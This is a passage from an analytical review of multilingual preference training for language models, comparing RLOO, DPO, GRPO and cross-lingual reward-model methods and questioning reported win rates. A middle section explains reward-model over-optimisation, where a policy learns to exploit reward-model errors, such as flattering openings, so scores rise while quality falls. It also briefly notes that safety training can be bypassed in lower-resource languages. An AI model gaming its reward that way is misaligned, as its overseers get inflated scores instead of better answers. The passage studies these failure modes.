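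Aya 23's earlier training included all 23 languages, so the "unseen" languages were new only to the preference stage. The reward model was also multilingual. The experiment shows that preference training can make a model more helpful in a language it was already trained on, even without preference data in that language. It provides no evidence about the thousands of languages in which the model has little ability.

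### English and summarisation

Dang and colleagues also report that English benefits from training in other languages, and they tested the models on a second task, summarising texts in 15 languages. The win rates against the original Aya 23 were:

| Training data | English, RLOO | English, DPO | Summaries, RLOO | Summaries, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | 47.5% | 52.0% | 58.0% | 52.5% |
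| 5 languages, 50,000 prompts | 55.5% | 50.5% | 65.1% | 50.5% |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 53.0% | 44.5% | 70.7% | 53.0% |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 53.0% | 57.5% | 68.9% | 56.7% |

The English columns are based on only 200 prompts. The claim that English benefits depends mainly on the RLOO models, and therefore on the English-only run that may have been unusually weak. The DPO results are more useful for judging whether languages interfere with one another. Dang and colleagues attributed the fall to 44.5% to interference, but a shortage of English data is a more likely explanation. The largest mixture also had 23 languages, yet English reached 57.5% there, the best English result of all eight models. The main difference for English was that it had 10,000 prompts instead of about 2,200. If the other 22 languages had caused the fall, 10,000 prompts in each of them should have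 lowered the English result further.

Under RLOO, training on 23 languages clearly beat training on five only in summarisation, where the result rose from 65.1% to 70.7%. The summarisation test used articles published in each language instead of translated prompts. Perhaps training in a language matters more when the model reads a long native text than when it answers a short translated question. The difference between the two runs may also be due to chance. Either way, the conclusion that five languages are enough for RLOO holds for the 200 general prompts but may not hold for every task.

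### How large is the advantage of online training?

Dang and colleagues report that RLOO outperforms DPO by up to 10.6 points, which is the gap between the two models trained on five languages (54.4% against 43.8%). This is a fair comparison on equal data, but RLOO did best on that mixture and DPO did almost its worst. Comparing the best model from each method is more useful to a developer choosing between them, and it reduces RLOO's advantage to 4.2 points (54.4% against 50.2%). DPO needed 230,000 prompts to get that close, compared with 50,000 for RLOO. On summaries, the gap between the best models is much wider, at 14 points.

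GPT-4-Turbo also compared the RLOO models with the DPO models. Averaged over 23 languages, RLOO won more often than it lost on all four mixtures, by 4 to 12.6 points. But when both models were trained on English alone, the DPO model won 46.5% of the English comparisons and the RLOO model won 37.5%. Most earlier research on preference training used only English, so a team working in that setting could reasonably have picked DPO.

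AI judges tend to favour longer answers, which complicates the comparison. The best DPO model wrote 234 tokens on average, the best RLOO model 171 and the original Aya 23 138. The judges' bias could have inflated DPO's win rates in particular, so RLOO's true advantage may be larger than 4.2 points. Dang and colleagues consider RLOO's answers close enough to the original length that this bias does not explain its large gains. They may be right, but RLOO's answers were still 24% longer than Aya 23's, and nobody has tested how much of the gain would remain if the lengths were equal.

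*CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) found that online preference training did no better than offline training, so the advantage of online training may also depend on the model and how its answers are scored.

### Comparisons with other models

The trained Aya 23 also beat three popular open models of similar size. Averaged over 23 languages, the best version of the RLOO model trained on 230,000 prompts won 69.5% of comparisons with Google's Gemma 1.1, 72.4% with Meta's Llama 3 and 77.5% with Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. Most of this advantage existed before preference training, although Dang and colleagues present the results as a success for it. The original Aya 23 already won 62.1%, 66.6% and 69.0% against the same models, so preference training added about 6 to 8.5 percentage points.

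The averages also depend on how badly the other models did outside English. Against Mistral's model, the RLOO model won 97% of comparisons in Greek but only 36.5% in English, where it lost 57.5%. It also lost to Llama 3 in English and, narrowly, in French. The other models' developers did not claim support for all 23 languages. The comparison is useful to someone choosing a chatbot for Greek speakers, but it provides little evidence about multilingual preference training.

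### Why did the largest RLOO run collapse?

Seven of the eight runs performed best at the end of training, after two passes through the data. In the other run, RLOO with 230,000 prompts, performance dropped sharply after half a pass, so Dang and colleagues reported results from an earlier version of the model. They suspect over-optimisation of the reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the reward model's score rising throughout training while the real quality of the answers eventually falls.

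It happens because a reward model only approximates what people (or other judges) prefer. Suppose it has learned to score Greek answers slightly too high when they open by praising the question. At first this hardly matters, because the language model seldom writes such answers. But when it does write one, that answer scores higher than the other answer to the same prompt, so RLOO makes it more likely. These answers become more common with each round until most Greek answers open with praise, and the average score has gone up although the answers are no better.

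The drift penalty is supposed to keep the language model close to answers that the reward model can score reliably. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), earlier research found that the penalty is not enough on its own. Dang and colleagues also set it low for RLOO, with β at 0.01. An answer that has become a million times as likely as it was at the start then loses only 0.14 points of its score, which a small error in the reward model is enough to outweigh.

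More languages could make the problem worse by giving the language model more errors to exploit. Dang and colleagues point out that people can bypass language models' safety training by writing in lower-resource languages. Reward models usually start out as language models, so they probably have similar weaknesses. The run that collapsed covered all 23 languages and used more prompts per language than any other 23-language run.

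This explanation is plausible but unproven. The clearest evidence would be a score that kept rising while the win rate fell, but Dang and colleagues do not report the scores. The number of languages alone can't explain the collapse either, because RLOO also trained on 23 languages with 50,000 prompts and finished without trouble. That run went through its prompts twice, for a total of 100,000, while the run that collapsed got into difficulty at about 115,000. Perhaps any of the RLOO models, including the one trained only on English, would have collapsed with a little more training. Extending the English-only run beyond 115,000 prompts would show whether the extra languages contributed to the collapse.

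DPO avoids this loop because it trains on fixed pairs and never uses the reward model to score new answers. That may be why its results continued to improve with 230,000 prompts. For RLOO, more data only gives more opportunity to exploit the reward model, unless that model is accurate in every language it scores.

### What happens when the rewards are correct?

One way to avoid errors from a reward model is to train on tasks that a program can check. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, did this with logic puzzles and maths problems in 11 languages. This was not preference training, because it used no preference pairs, reward model or AI judge. It is still relevant because a program can check a numerical answer as accurately in Swahili as in English, so if training in one language helps or harms another, a biased reward model can't be the reason.

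The method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), resembles RLOO. The model writes several answers to each problem, eight here, and training favours those that score above the group's average. A correct answer earned one point and could earn another half point for following the required format and another half point for the language of its reasoning (the working written before the final answer). Incorrect answers earned nothing.

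Dobler and colleagues compared two versions of the language bonus. The "native" condition rewarded the model for reasoning in the language of the prompt, while the "English" condition rewarded it for reasoning in English, whatever the language of the prompt. The same Bengali problem could therefore appear in both conditions, with only the language of the reasoning differing. "Native" does not mean that native speakers judged the answers or that the problems had local content.

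Dobler and colleagues trained nine small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each of 11 languages separately and on all 11 together. Rewarding reasoning in English gave better results on average than rewarding reasoning in the native language, by 1.3 to 4.1 points depending on the model. The difference was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, German, Chinese or Japanese. These figures probably understate the disadvantage of rewarding native-language reasoning in weaker languages, because the team tried it only where a model already used the language in at least 2.5% of its reasoning.

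Transfer between languages was strong. This table shows how many percentage points the models gained on new examples of the puzzles they had practised, averaged over all nine models and with English reasoning rewarded:

| Language of training prompts | Gain on French puzzles | Gain on Swahili puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| English | 21.8 | 17.3 |
| Spanish | 24.6 | 18.6 |
| French | 25.6 | 19.0 |
| Telugu | 20.8 | 20.5 |
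| Swahili | 19.3 | 32.2 |
| All 11 languages | 23.2 | 20.7 |

Spanish prompts improved performance in French almost as much as French prompts did. Swahili improved much more with its own prompts than with any others, including the mixture of all 11 languages, which contained only about an eleventh as much Swahili. The Swahili result differs from the RLOO results of Dang and colleagues, where a language's own prompts made no visible difference, but they tested no language as poorly resourced as Swahili or Telugu.

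Much of Swahili's advantage was specific to the practised puzzles. On new types of puzzle, training in Swahili raised Swahili scores by 7.4 points, training in Bengali by 6.6 and training in English by 5.9. French scores rose more after training in Russian (9.4 points) than after training in French (8.7). The models may have learned to read particular puzzles in Swahili, which doesn't help much with anything else.

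Training with correct rewards still made some models worse. The ready-made 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved slightly on easy maths, but on hard maths it lost 15.7 points in the language it had trained on and 20.7 points in other languages. Using only English prompts mostly avoided such losses, while mixing all 11 languages was less effective. Training Qwen3 models on Swahili or Telugu also made them much worse at unfamiliar tasks with a lot of English text when the prompts were in other languages. Dobler and colleagues used no drift penalty, ran each combination once and kept the same settings throughout, so more careful training might avoid some of these losses.

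Dang and colleagues used a drift penalty, and their average scores on general tests barely changed. On a maths test in seven languages, the average fell from 36.6% to 35.1% after RLOO, but the Spanish score fell from 45.2% to 38.4%. The Spanish test is small enough that this drop could be due to chance, but a real loss of the same size would be just as hard to see in the average.

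## Can a reward model trained on English preferences serve other languages?

Dang and colleagues used a multilingual reward model to score answers in 23 languages. A reward model trained only on English preferences would be cheaper to build, because nobody would have to collect preference pairs in Danish or Turkish.

There is a good argument that a reward model trained on English preferences should also work for other languages, such as Danish. Since preference training compares answers to the same prompt, the model only has to rank Danish answers against one another. If its developers start from a multilingual language model, it can already process Danish. It then only needs to learn from the English labels what makes an answer good, and an answer that is accurate, complete and clear in English usually remains so in Danish.

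### Human ratings in six languages

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tested this argument with human judgements. For summarisation they used Seahorse, a dataset of human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. For dialogue they used the OpenAssistant volunteers' comparisons in English, Spanish and Russian. They trained a separate reward model on each language's data and applied it to the other languages. This let them check, for example, whether ratings of English summaries improved Turkish summaries as much as ratings of Turkish summaries did.

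They used the scores for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n. In best-of-n, the model writes n answers (64 here) and returns the one with the highest score, with no further training. Judges then compared the resulting answers with those the same model gave before preferences were used. The judges were GPT-4, Google's PaLM-2-L and, for English and Spanish only, people who described themselves as native or advanced speakers.

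With best-of-64 summaries, the English reward model had a higher win rate than the language's own reward model in all five other languages, according to both AI judges. The difference was between 3.7 and 7.1 points with PaLM-2-L as the judge. English had the most ratings, about 14,000 compared with roughly 8,000 for each of the others. That can't be the whole explanation, because Turkish had fewer than 8,000 and its reward model also beat every other language's own with GPT-4 as the judge. Under reinforcement learning, the English reward model and each language's own differed by less than a point, according to GPT-4.

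Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model picks up quirks of the language it was trained on. A Spanish reward model, for example, might overvalue a certain phrase, so selecting for high scores would favour summaries that contain it. An English reward model would not have learned to overvalue that phrase. To test this, they predicted the scores using only the words in each summary. This explained 65% of the variation when a reward model scored its own language and 63% when it scored another. The difference fits their explanation but is very small.

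The human judgements are less favourable to English. These are the win rates for Spanish answers:

| Task and method | People: English reward model | People: Spanish reward model | GPT-4: English reward model | GPT-4: Spanish reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-n | 67.4% | 69.0% | 62.7% | 59.8% |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning | 65.9% | 62.7% | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Dialogue, best-of-n | 52.0% | 56.4% | 58.0% | 56.6% |

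GPT-4 favoured the English reward model in all three rows, while people favoured the Spanish one in two of them. None of the human differences is reliable, since people made only 100 comparisons for each best-of-n result and 250 for each reinforcement learning result. For summaries, the English ratings clearly helped. In dialogue, where judgements depend more on taste, people saw almost no improvement from the English reward model. The paper's best-known figure, a human win rate above 70%, comes from using the Spanish reward model on English dialogue, whereas most developers need to use an English reward model on other languages.

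It is also unclear what the reward models learned. On Spanish dialogue, the English reward model agreed with the human label 68.4% of the time, and a rule based only on answer length agreed 68.1% of the time. The reward models didn't simply follow length, but some of what transfers between languages may be something as basic as answer length.

### English pairs against translated pairs

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) called English the lingua franca of reward modelling. They took 86,000 English preference pairs, many of them labelled by other models, and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained one reward model on each version and used translations of RewardBench, an English test, to measure how often each model scored the better answer higher.

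At 3 billion parameters, the English reward model beat the one trained on translations in all four languages, by 2.6 to 6 points. The advantage almost disappeared at 7 billion:

| Test language | Llama 3B: English pairs | Llama 3B: translated pairs | Qwen 7B: English pairs | Qwen 7B: translated pairs | Qwen 7B, ordinary chat: English pairs | Qwen 7B, ordinary chat: translated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
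| Spanish | 79.3% | 75.0% | 80.1% | 81.0% | 82.1% | 84.1% |
| Italian | 79.0% | 73.0% | 80.0% | 79.1% | 82.4% | 80.2% |
| Korean | 71.6% | 67.3% | 73.3% | 72.7% | 68.2% | 72.9% |
| Chinese | 70.2% | 65.6% | 70.7% | 69.6% | 55.0% | 67.9% |

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of task. In Chinese, the smaller Llama reward model scored 79.3% on reasoning with English pairs and only 52.6% with translated ones. On ordinary Chinese chat, the English pairs did much worse, and the larger Qwen reward model was barely better than chance. An English reward model can apparently recognise correct code in a Chinese conversation and still have trouble telling which of two Chinese chat answers is better.

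Hong and colleagues attribute the advantage of English to how little training on it changes the underlying language model. They gave each reward model the same passages in five languages and compared its internal representations of them. Training on English kept the representations closest to the original model's, while training on Korean made them most similar across the five languages. Translation errors are another likely cause. The Llama reward model trained on Chinese translations scored 86.6% on reasoning in English, so it had learned something about reasoning, but it could hardly apply this in Chinese. Perhaps it had learned to rely on quirks of the translated text.

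This experiment's result is good evidence against translating English preference pairs to train a reward model. It doesn't show that English labels are better than labels from native speakers, because no Korean or Chinese speaker supplied preferences.

Hong and colleagues also used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B. They generated four answers from the model for each of 10,000 translated prompts, then trained it with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. When the English reward model scored the answers, the win rate against GPT-4-Turbo, as judged by GPT-4o, rose by as much as 9.3 points (in Spanish). The reward models trained on translated data did no better in any of the four languages.

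### CroCo: choosing between a model's own answers

*CroCo*, published in May 2026, develops this approach. Zhang and colleagues translated 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Two models, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B, then wrote 64 answers to every prompt in each of the seven languages, or 1.28 million answers per language and model. A Skywork reward model scored all the answers. It was trained only on English preference data, but its base model, Qwen3-8B, is multilingual.

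For each prompt, the chosen answer is the one with the highest score. The obvious choice for the rejected answer would be the one with the lowest, but *CroCo* takes the answer whose score is closest to

$$\mu_x - 2\sigma_x$$

where μ_x is the mean of the 64 scores and σ_x their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. If the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 3 and the best answer scores 16, the pair consists of that answer and the one closest to 4. With scores on a bell curve, only one or two of the 64 would be lower. The rule comes from *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), which compared 21 ways of pairing answers from different parts of the score range in English and found that this position for the rejected answer was critical for DPO.

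The rejected answers can be very bad. For an English prompt about a drain plug, EuroLLM's rejected answer switched to self-driving vehicles.

Zhang and colleagues compared DPO on these pairs with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on the translated answers from the original dataset and the other on only the model's own highest-scoring answers. The table shows the change on 32 tests of things like reading comprehension and knowledge after training on all seven languages together. Each range runs from the worst language to the best.

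| Training | aya-3B | EuroLLM-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on translated answers | −11.3 to −3.8 | −9.9 to −3.8 |
| Fine-tuning on highest-scoring answers | −10.5 to −4.5 | −2.7 to +5.0 |
| DPO on pairs | −0.5 to +0.6 | −1.3 to +1.2 |

DPO mostly left these abilities unchanged. (The paper's text reports improvements for aya-3B in 11 of 14 settings, but its main table shows only seven, all under a point.) Zhang and colleagues argue that clumsy translation does less harm in DPO because the model is trained on the difference between two answers, whereas fine-tuning trains it to copy one answer, faults included. That is plausible, but they also used a learning rate 40 times higher for fine-tuning, which probably changed the parameters much more and may have caused some of the damage.

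Even the translated prompts may have been unnecessary. Averaged over five of the six languages other than English, EuroLLM gained 0.6 points from DPO on English pairs alone and 0.3 from DPO on pairs in the language being tested. In Italian, the sixth, it lost 0.7 points with English pairs and gained 3.6 with Italian ones, but Italian had only three tests and its results were erratic throughout the study.

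The gains are clearer in open-ended writing. AI judges compared answers from before and after DPO on 498 prompts per language, with an adjustment for length. The abstract reports wins in 28 of 30 comparisons but doesn't list them. The seven main languages, with two models and two judges, provide 28 comparisons, of which DPO won 26. The average win rates depend a good deal on the judge:

| Model | Judge: Qwen3.6 | Judge: Magistral |
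|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| aya-3B | 61.0% | 51.8% |

Both losses came from Magistral's judgements of aya-3B, in Danish and English. DPO narrowed the gap between the trained models and larger Gemma models in most languages according to Qwen3.6's judgements, but only in English according to Magistral's. Zhang and colleagues trust Magistral less because it was much less accurate on M-RewardBench, a translated test for judges and reward models. But Qwen3.6 comes from the same family as the Skywork reward model's base model, and the two may favour similar responses, in which case Qwen3.6 would overstate the improvement. The study had no human judges, who could have settled this.

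The most encouraging results for avoiding new labels come from smaller languages. Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM separately on Irish, Maltese, Welsh and Galician, and DPO beat the starting model and both kinds of fine-tuning in every language. Galician and Welsh had the highest win rates, followed by Maltese and Irish, and Magistral gave a similar order. DPO narrowed the gap to Gemma only in Galician and Maltese. All four languages use the Latin alphabet, and nobody measured how accurately the reward model ranks answers in any of them.

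### Why an offset between languages can be harmless

An equal error in every Turkish score cancels out within Turkish, as it does in RLOO, but not between languages. Take three English answers and exact Turkish translations of them, and suppose the reward model adds 3 points to anything in Turkish:

| Answer | English score | Turkish score |
|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 6 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 7 |
| C (worst) | 1 | 4 |

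A beats B by 2 points in both languages, so the reward model implies that A should win about 88% of the time in each. *CroCo*'s rule also picks the same rejected answer, because adding 3 to all 64 scores raises the target by 3. It would pick the same answer even if the reward model multiplied the Turkish scores by a positive constant.

The offset does distort comparisons between languages. The Turkish version of B scores 7 and the English version of A scores 6, so the reward model gives B a 73% chance of winning. Without the offset, that chance would be 12%. If a developer pooled all six answers and trained on the highest-scoring ones, the language model would mostly learn to write in Turkish.

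In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave reward models the same content in 23 languages and found that lower-resource languages tended to get higher scores. One test question asked why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse answer accepted that premise. An older Skywork reward model scored this answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, though it ranked the better answer first in both languages. Methods that compare answers across languages have to correct for such differences. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) does so by calibrating its scores for each pair of languages.

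*CroCo* is more exposed to this problem than its argument suggests. Its appendices describe multilingual pairs in which the chosen answer is in one language and the rejected answer in another, so ranking answers within each language isn't enough. The offsets happened to be small. The average scores of the seven languages differed by at most about 0.9 points, while the scores within a language had a standard deviation of about 6. If the scores are normally distributed, a random answer from the highest-scoring language would outscore one from the lowest-scoring language about 54% of the time. But the same method might fail with a reward model or a set of languages that had larger offsets.

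Errors that affect only some answers in a language can change how a reward model ranks them. It might give lower scores to Korean answers that use the right level of politeness because their verb endings are rarer in its training data. Correcting for the average Korean score would not fix this. *Relic* (2025) reports that reward models trained on high-resource languages are often unreliable on lower-resource Indian languages, so success in Danish and Galician is weak evidence that a reward model will work in those languages.

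### Where English tastes can remain

A reward model that ranks answers well in every language may still reflect the tastes of the people or models that labelled its English data. We can treat its score as the sum of general quality, which everyone values, and the labellers' taste. In a hypothetical case, bluntness adds 1 point for English labellers and subtracts 1 point for Japanese readers. If a blunt answer is also better than its rival by 5 points of quality, it wins by 6 points with the English labellers and by 4 with the Japanese readers, so the English reward model ranks the pair correctly for both groups. If it is better by only half a point, it wins by 1.5 points with the English labellers but loses by half a point with the Japanese readers, so the model ranks the pair wrongly for Japanese readers.

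Most of the experiments above resemble the first case. A small model that writes 64 answers will produce some that are confused or off topic, and a reward model can train it away from those whatever the labellers' tastes. As models improve, fewer answers will be plainly bad and more comparisons will resemble the second case. Taste can already affect *CroCo*'s pairs, because the chosen answer is the top-ranked of 64. If several answers are about equally good, the labellers' tastes may decide which one the model learns from.

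Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the scores may reflect taste. EuroLLM refused a potentially harmful English request in all four answers they show. The shorter refusals scored lower, and the highest-scoring one also suggested ethical alternatives. Some readers would find those suggestions helpful and others preachy, but an English reward model will encourage them in every language.

Common tests would not reveal such a bias. M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench, keeps the original English labels, so a high score in Korean means that the reward model agrees with those labels when it reads Korean. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained a language model with each of 17 reward models and had it answer questions about different cultures. The reward models' accuracy on M-RewardBench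 explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while their accuracy on a new test built around ten cultures explained more than 60%. On the new test, a Skywork reward model picked the culturally appropriate answer out of four 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But much of that test concerns knowledge of a culture, which a reward model can have without sharing its people's preferences.

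AI judges can hide the problem in the same way. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) found that a reward signal derived from English was more accurate, on average across five European languages, than a reward model trained on users' multilingual votes from Chatbot Arena. But the paper measured accuracy by agreement with GPT-4o, so a reward model that had correctly learned what French users like would score lower wherever GPT-4o disagreed with them. The result is therefore weaker evidence against collecting votes in each language than it seems.

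Wu and colleagues expect less transfer on culture-specific tasks. A direct test would train two reward models on equal numbers of human labels, one set in English and the other in a language such as Korean, and then ask Korean speakers to judge good answers that the two models rank differently. The closest existing result is Wu and colleagues' human comparison in Spanish dialogue, where the Spanish reward model led the English one by 4.4 points. For a lead of that size to be twice its standard error, the study would have needed about 1,000 comparisons for each reward model, ten times as many as it had.

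## How can a language with little preference data borrow from others?

A developer can train a model in Swahili with a reward model trained on English preferences, without asking any Swahili speakers for judgements. The developer can also use a model's English answers as a guide, translate English preference pairs, or first train the model on data from several languages so that it learns a new one quickly. These methods differ in how far they assume that speakers of different languages prefer the same answers.

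### Matching the English answer

Maths is the easiest place to start, because a correct solution is correct in any language. Models still solve fewer problems in Swahili than in English. She, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *MAPO*, tried to close this gap by favouring answers that agree with the model's English answer. For each problem, the method works as follows:

1. The model answers the problem in English and writes several answers in another language, say Swahili.
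2. A translation model calculates how likely it would be to translate each Swahili answer into exactly that English answer.
3. For any two Swahili answers, the one with the higher probability becomes the chosen answer and the other becomes the rejected one.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the process repeats with new answers from the trained model.

No person or AI judge marks the answers, and scoring them doesn't require the correct solution. She et al. also tried using the probability directly as the reward in proximal policy optimisation, but they mainly report results from three rounds of DPO.

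The researchers translated 1,700 problems into nine languages and trained several maths models. One model with 7 billion parameters improved its average accuracy across ten languages from 41.2% to 57.4% on MSVAMP, a test unlike the training problems. Its accuracy rose from 27.7% to 48.8% in Bengali and from 39.4% to 56.0% in Swahili. A rival method, which fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions and so needed an answer key, averaged only 48.7%.

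The Swahili result is higher than the model's original English score of 46.4%, so the model can't just have copied its English ability into Swahili. A likely explanation is that correct solutions resemble one another across languages more than mistakes do. Favouring agreement would then favour correct working, even though many of the English answers were probably wrong.

Gains were smaller on a second test, MGSM, where the same model's average rose by 2.1 points. Two stronger models of the same size gained 6.1 and 9.3 points. English had no preference pairs of its own, and the first model's English score rose on MSVAMP but fell from 52.0% to 45.6% on MGSM, although She et al. report that English improved. The drop could be chance, since MGSM has only 250 questions per language.

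MAPO's assumption is reasonable for arithmetic but much less so for ordinary conversation. Suppose someone asks in Swahili what to serve at a wedding, and the model's English answer suggests a tiered cake and champagne. The score will favour a Swahili answer that suggests the same over one that suggests pilau, a spiced rice dish common at weddings on the Swahili coast. The MAPO paper tests the method only on maths.

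### Using what a model learned from English preferences

Outside maths, there is often no single correct answer to match. Another approach uses the preferences that a model has already learned from English pairs. Comparing a model's probabilities before and after DPO shows which answers its training favours. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* applies this comparison to answers in other languages. For a French answer y, the score is:

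$$\text{score}(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x_{\text{en}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x_{\text{en}})} - \alpha|y|$$

Here π is the model after English DPO and π_ref is the same model before it. The prompt x_en is in English, with an added instruction to answer in French. The last term penalises length.

The model writes ten French answers to the French version of the prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair. The next model is trained on these pairs with DPO, plus an extra term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer. This new model then writes the answers for a second round.

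This method, known as ICR, never compares a French answer with an English one. An earlier method by the same team used the gap between languages as its signal, assuming that a model's English answers are usually better. In the team's own comparison, the earlier method raised the average win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 12.3% to 13.9%, while ICR raised it to 18.2%.

GPT-4 judged these comparisons between the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model being trained and GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model. The team had translated 3,000 English prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French. Without the length adjustment, the average win rate almost doubled, from 13.7% to 26.4%. But answers also became about a third longer over the two rounds, so the adjusted gain of 6 points is the safer estimate.

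A separate run covered English, Bengali, Swahili and Thai. Win rates rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali, from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili and from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, but the paper gives only unadjusted figures for these languages. ICR helped least in Swahili, where the starting model was weakest, which is a common problem for methods in which the model both writes and scores the answers.

In the four European languages other than English, the method's choice between two answers matched GPT-4o's 65% of the time when it scored them with the English prompt and 56% with the original one. When the model translated each answer into English before scoring it, agreement fell to 47%, slightly worse than guessing. The comparison somewhat favours the English prompt, because the test pairs were selected using that version. However, the three versions ranked in the same order after training, and training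 on scores from translated answers made the model worse in every language except English.

With ICR, a developer doesn't have to translate any answers, but the preferences still come from the initial English pairs, which were taken from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a model. The paper leaves cultural differences to future work.

### Ranking answers in two languages at once

Translating English preference pairs gives a developer two answers in the new language and leaves two perfectly good English ones unused. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, put all four to work in a method called cross-lingual ranking preference optimisation (CRPO). For a Swahili prompt, CRPO trains the model to rank the answers in this order:

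1. the chosen Swahili answer
2. the chosen English answer
3. the rejected Swahili answer
4. the rejected English answer

Lee and colleagues ranked the good English answer second and the bad Swahili answer third, an order that a Swahili speaker who knows no English might reasonably object to. They chose it because their models learned to write in the right language more easily than they learned to write well. Ranking every Swahili answer above every English one might have taught the models mainly to use Swahili.

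The ranking gives six comparisons. CRPO applies DPO's loss to each one and adds up the results with different weights:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i \text{ above } j} \Delta_{ij}\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big), \qquad s_i = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)}$$

With a single pair and a weight of 1, this is exactly the DPO loss. The weight Δ_ij comes from research on search engines, where a mistake near the top of the results matters more than one further down. In the main version of CRPO, it is:

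$$\Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j|\left(\frac{1}{\log(1+d)} - \frac{1}{\log(2+d)}\right)$$

G is a fixed value for each kind of answer: 9, 7, 5 and 4 in the order above. The distance d is the number of places between the two answers in the model's current ranking. If the model already ranks them correctly, the weights are as follows (using logarithms to base 2; another base would scale them all equally):

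| Comparison | Difference in G | Places apart | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen Swahili over chosen English | 2 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Chosen Swahili over rejected Swahili | 4 | 2 | 0.52 |
| Chosen Swahili over rejected English | 5 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Chosen English over rejected Swahili | 2 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Chosen English over rejected English | 3 | 2 | 0.39 |
| Rejected Swahili over rejected English | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |

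Lee and colleagues chose the values of G so that quality would count for more than language, but the distance term partly undoes this. In a correct ranking, the comparison between the two chosen answers has a higher weight than the comparison between the two Swahili answers, although only the Swahili comparison shows the model which Swahili answer is better. The weight of the Swahili comparison rises to 1.48 whenever the two Swahili answers are next to each other in the model's ranking.

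The full loss is 20% ranking and 80% imitation of the chosen answer in the target language. The model therefore spends much of its training copying translated text.

### How well does CRPO work?

Lee and colleagues took 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and had OpenAI's gpt-5-chat translate them into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. They used 90% for training. The same gpt-5-chat then compared each trained model with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning, on 805 translated questions. A win rate below 50% therefore means that preference training made the answers worse. These are the length-adjusted results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

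| Language | Fine-tuning plus DPO | CLO | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 60.2% | 58.7% | 62.5% |
| Indonesian | 59.2% | 52.4% | 68.0% |
| Korean | 65.0% | 53.9% | 68.5% |
| Swahili | 46.2% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Bengali | 34.8% | 35.7% | 53.9% |

CLO, CRPO's predecessor, uses a single comparison, in which the target-language answer is always chosen over the English one. If one answer is a translation of the other, the model can learn from the pair which language to use but not what makes an answer good. This probably explains why CLO did worse than ordinary DPO in four of the five languages.

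CLO also seems to have damaged some models. On a Swahili reading test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%, Llama 3 scored 28.7% after CLO and 49.2% after CRPO. Two of CRPO's authors had worked on CLO, so they presumably knew how to run it. However, all three methods used the same learning rate, which may have suited CRPO best.

CRPO's 15.6-point lead over DPO in Swahili came with Llama 3, the most favourable case. Its Swahili win rate was 50.8% with a Mistral model and 44.1% with Llama 2. Across the three models, CRPO scored below 50% in three of six cases in the two lower-resource languages, Swahili and Bengali. It usually did less harm than DPO there, but a developer with a weak base model might do better to skip preference training.

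The exact ranking is also a doubtful explanation for the Swahili result. Lee and colleagues tried two other sets of values for G on Llama 3. One placed the rejected Swahili answer above the chosen English one and reached 67.4% in Swahili, compared with 61.9% for the set they adopted. The other kept the original order with different spacing and reached 66.4%. The adopted set did better in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean. Giving all six comparisons equal weight worked less well and led models to answer in English, so some form of unequal weighting does seem to matter.

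A more serious concern is that gpt-5-chat both translated the training answers and judged the results. Language models may favour text that resembles their own, and CRPO raised the probability of the chosen translations more than the other methods did, which could have inflated CRPO's lead. The English-trained Skywork reward model used in CroCo also scored CRPO's Swahili answers higher than DPO's, with averages of 1.12 and −0.21. The lead therefore doesn't depend entirely on one judge, but no Swahili speaker compared the answers.

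### Learning a good starting point

The methods so far need no judgements from speakers of the target language. A developer who can afford a hundred or so could instead use other languages to prepare the model to learn from them. Lin and colleagues do this with model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a technique for finding parameters that adapt quickly to a new task. Each language is a task, and training alternates between two steps:

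$$\theta_\tau = \theta - \alpha\nabla L_\tau(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{\tau}\nabla L_\tau(\theta_\tau)$$

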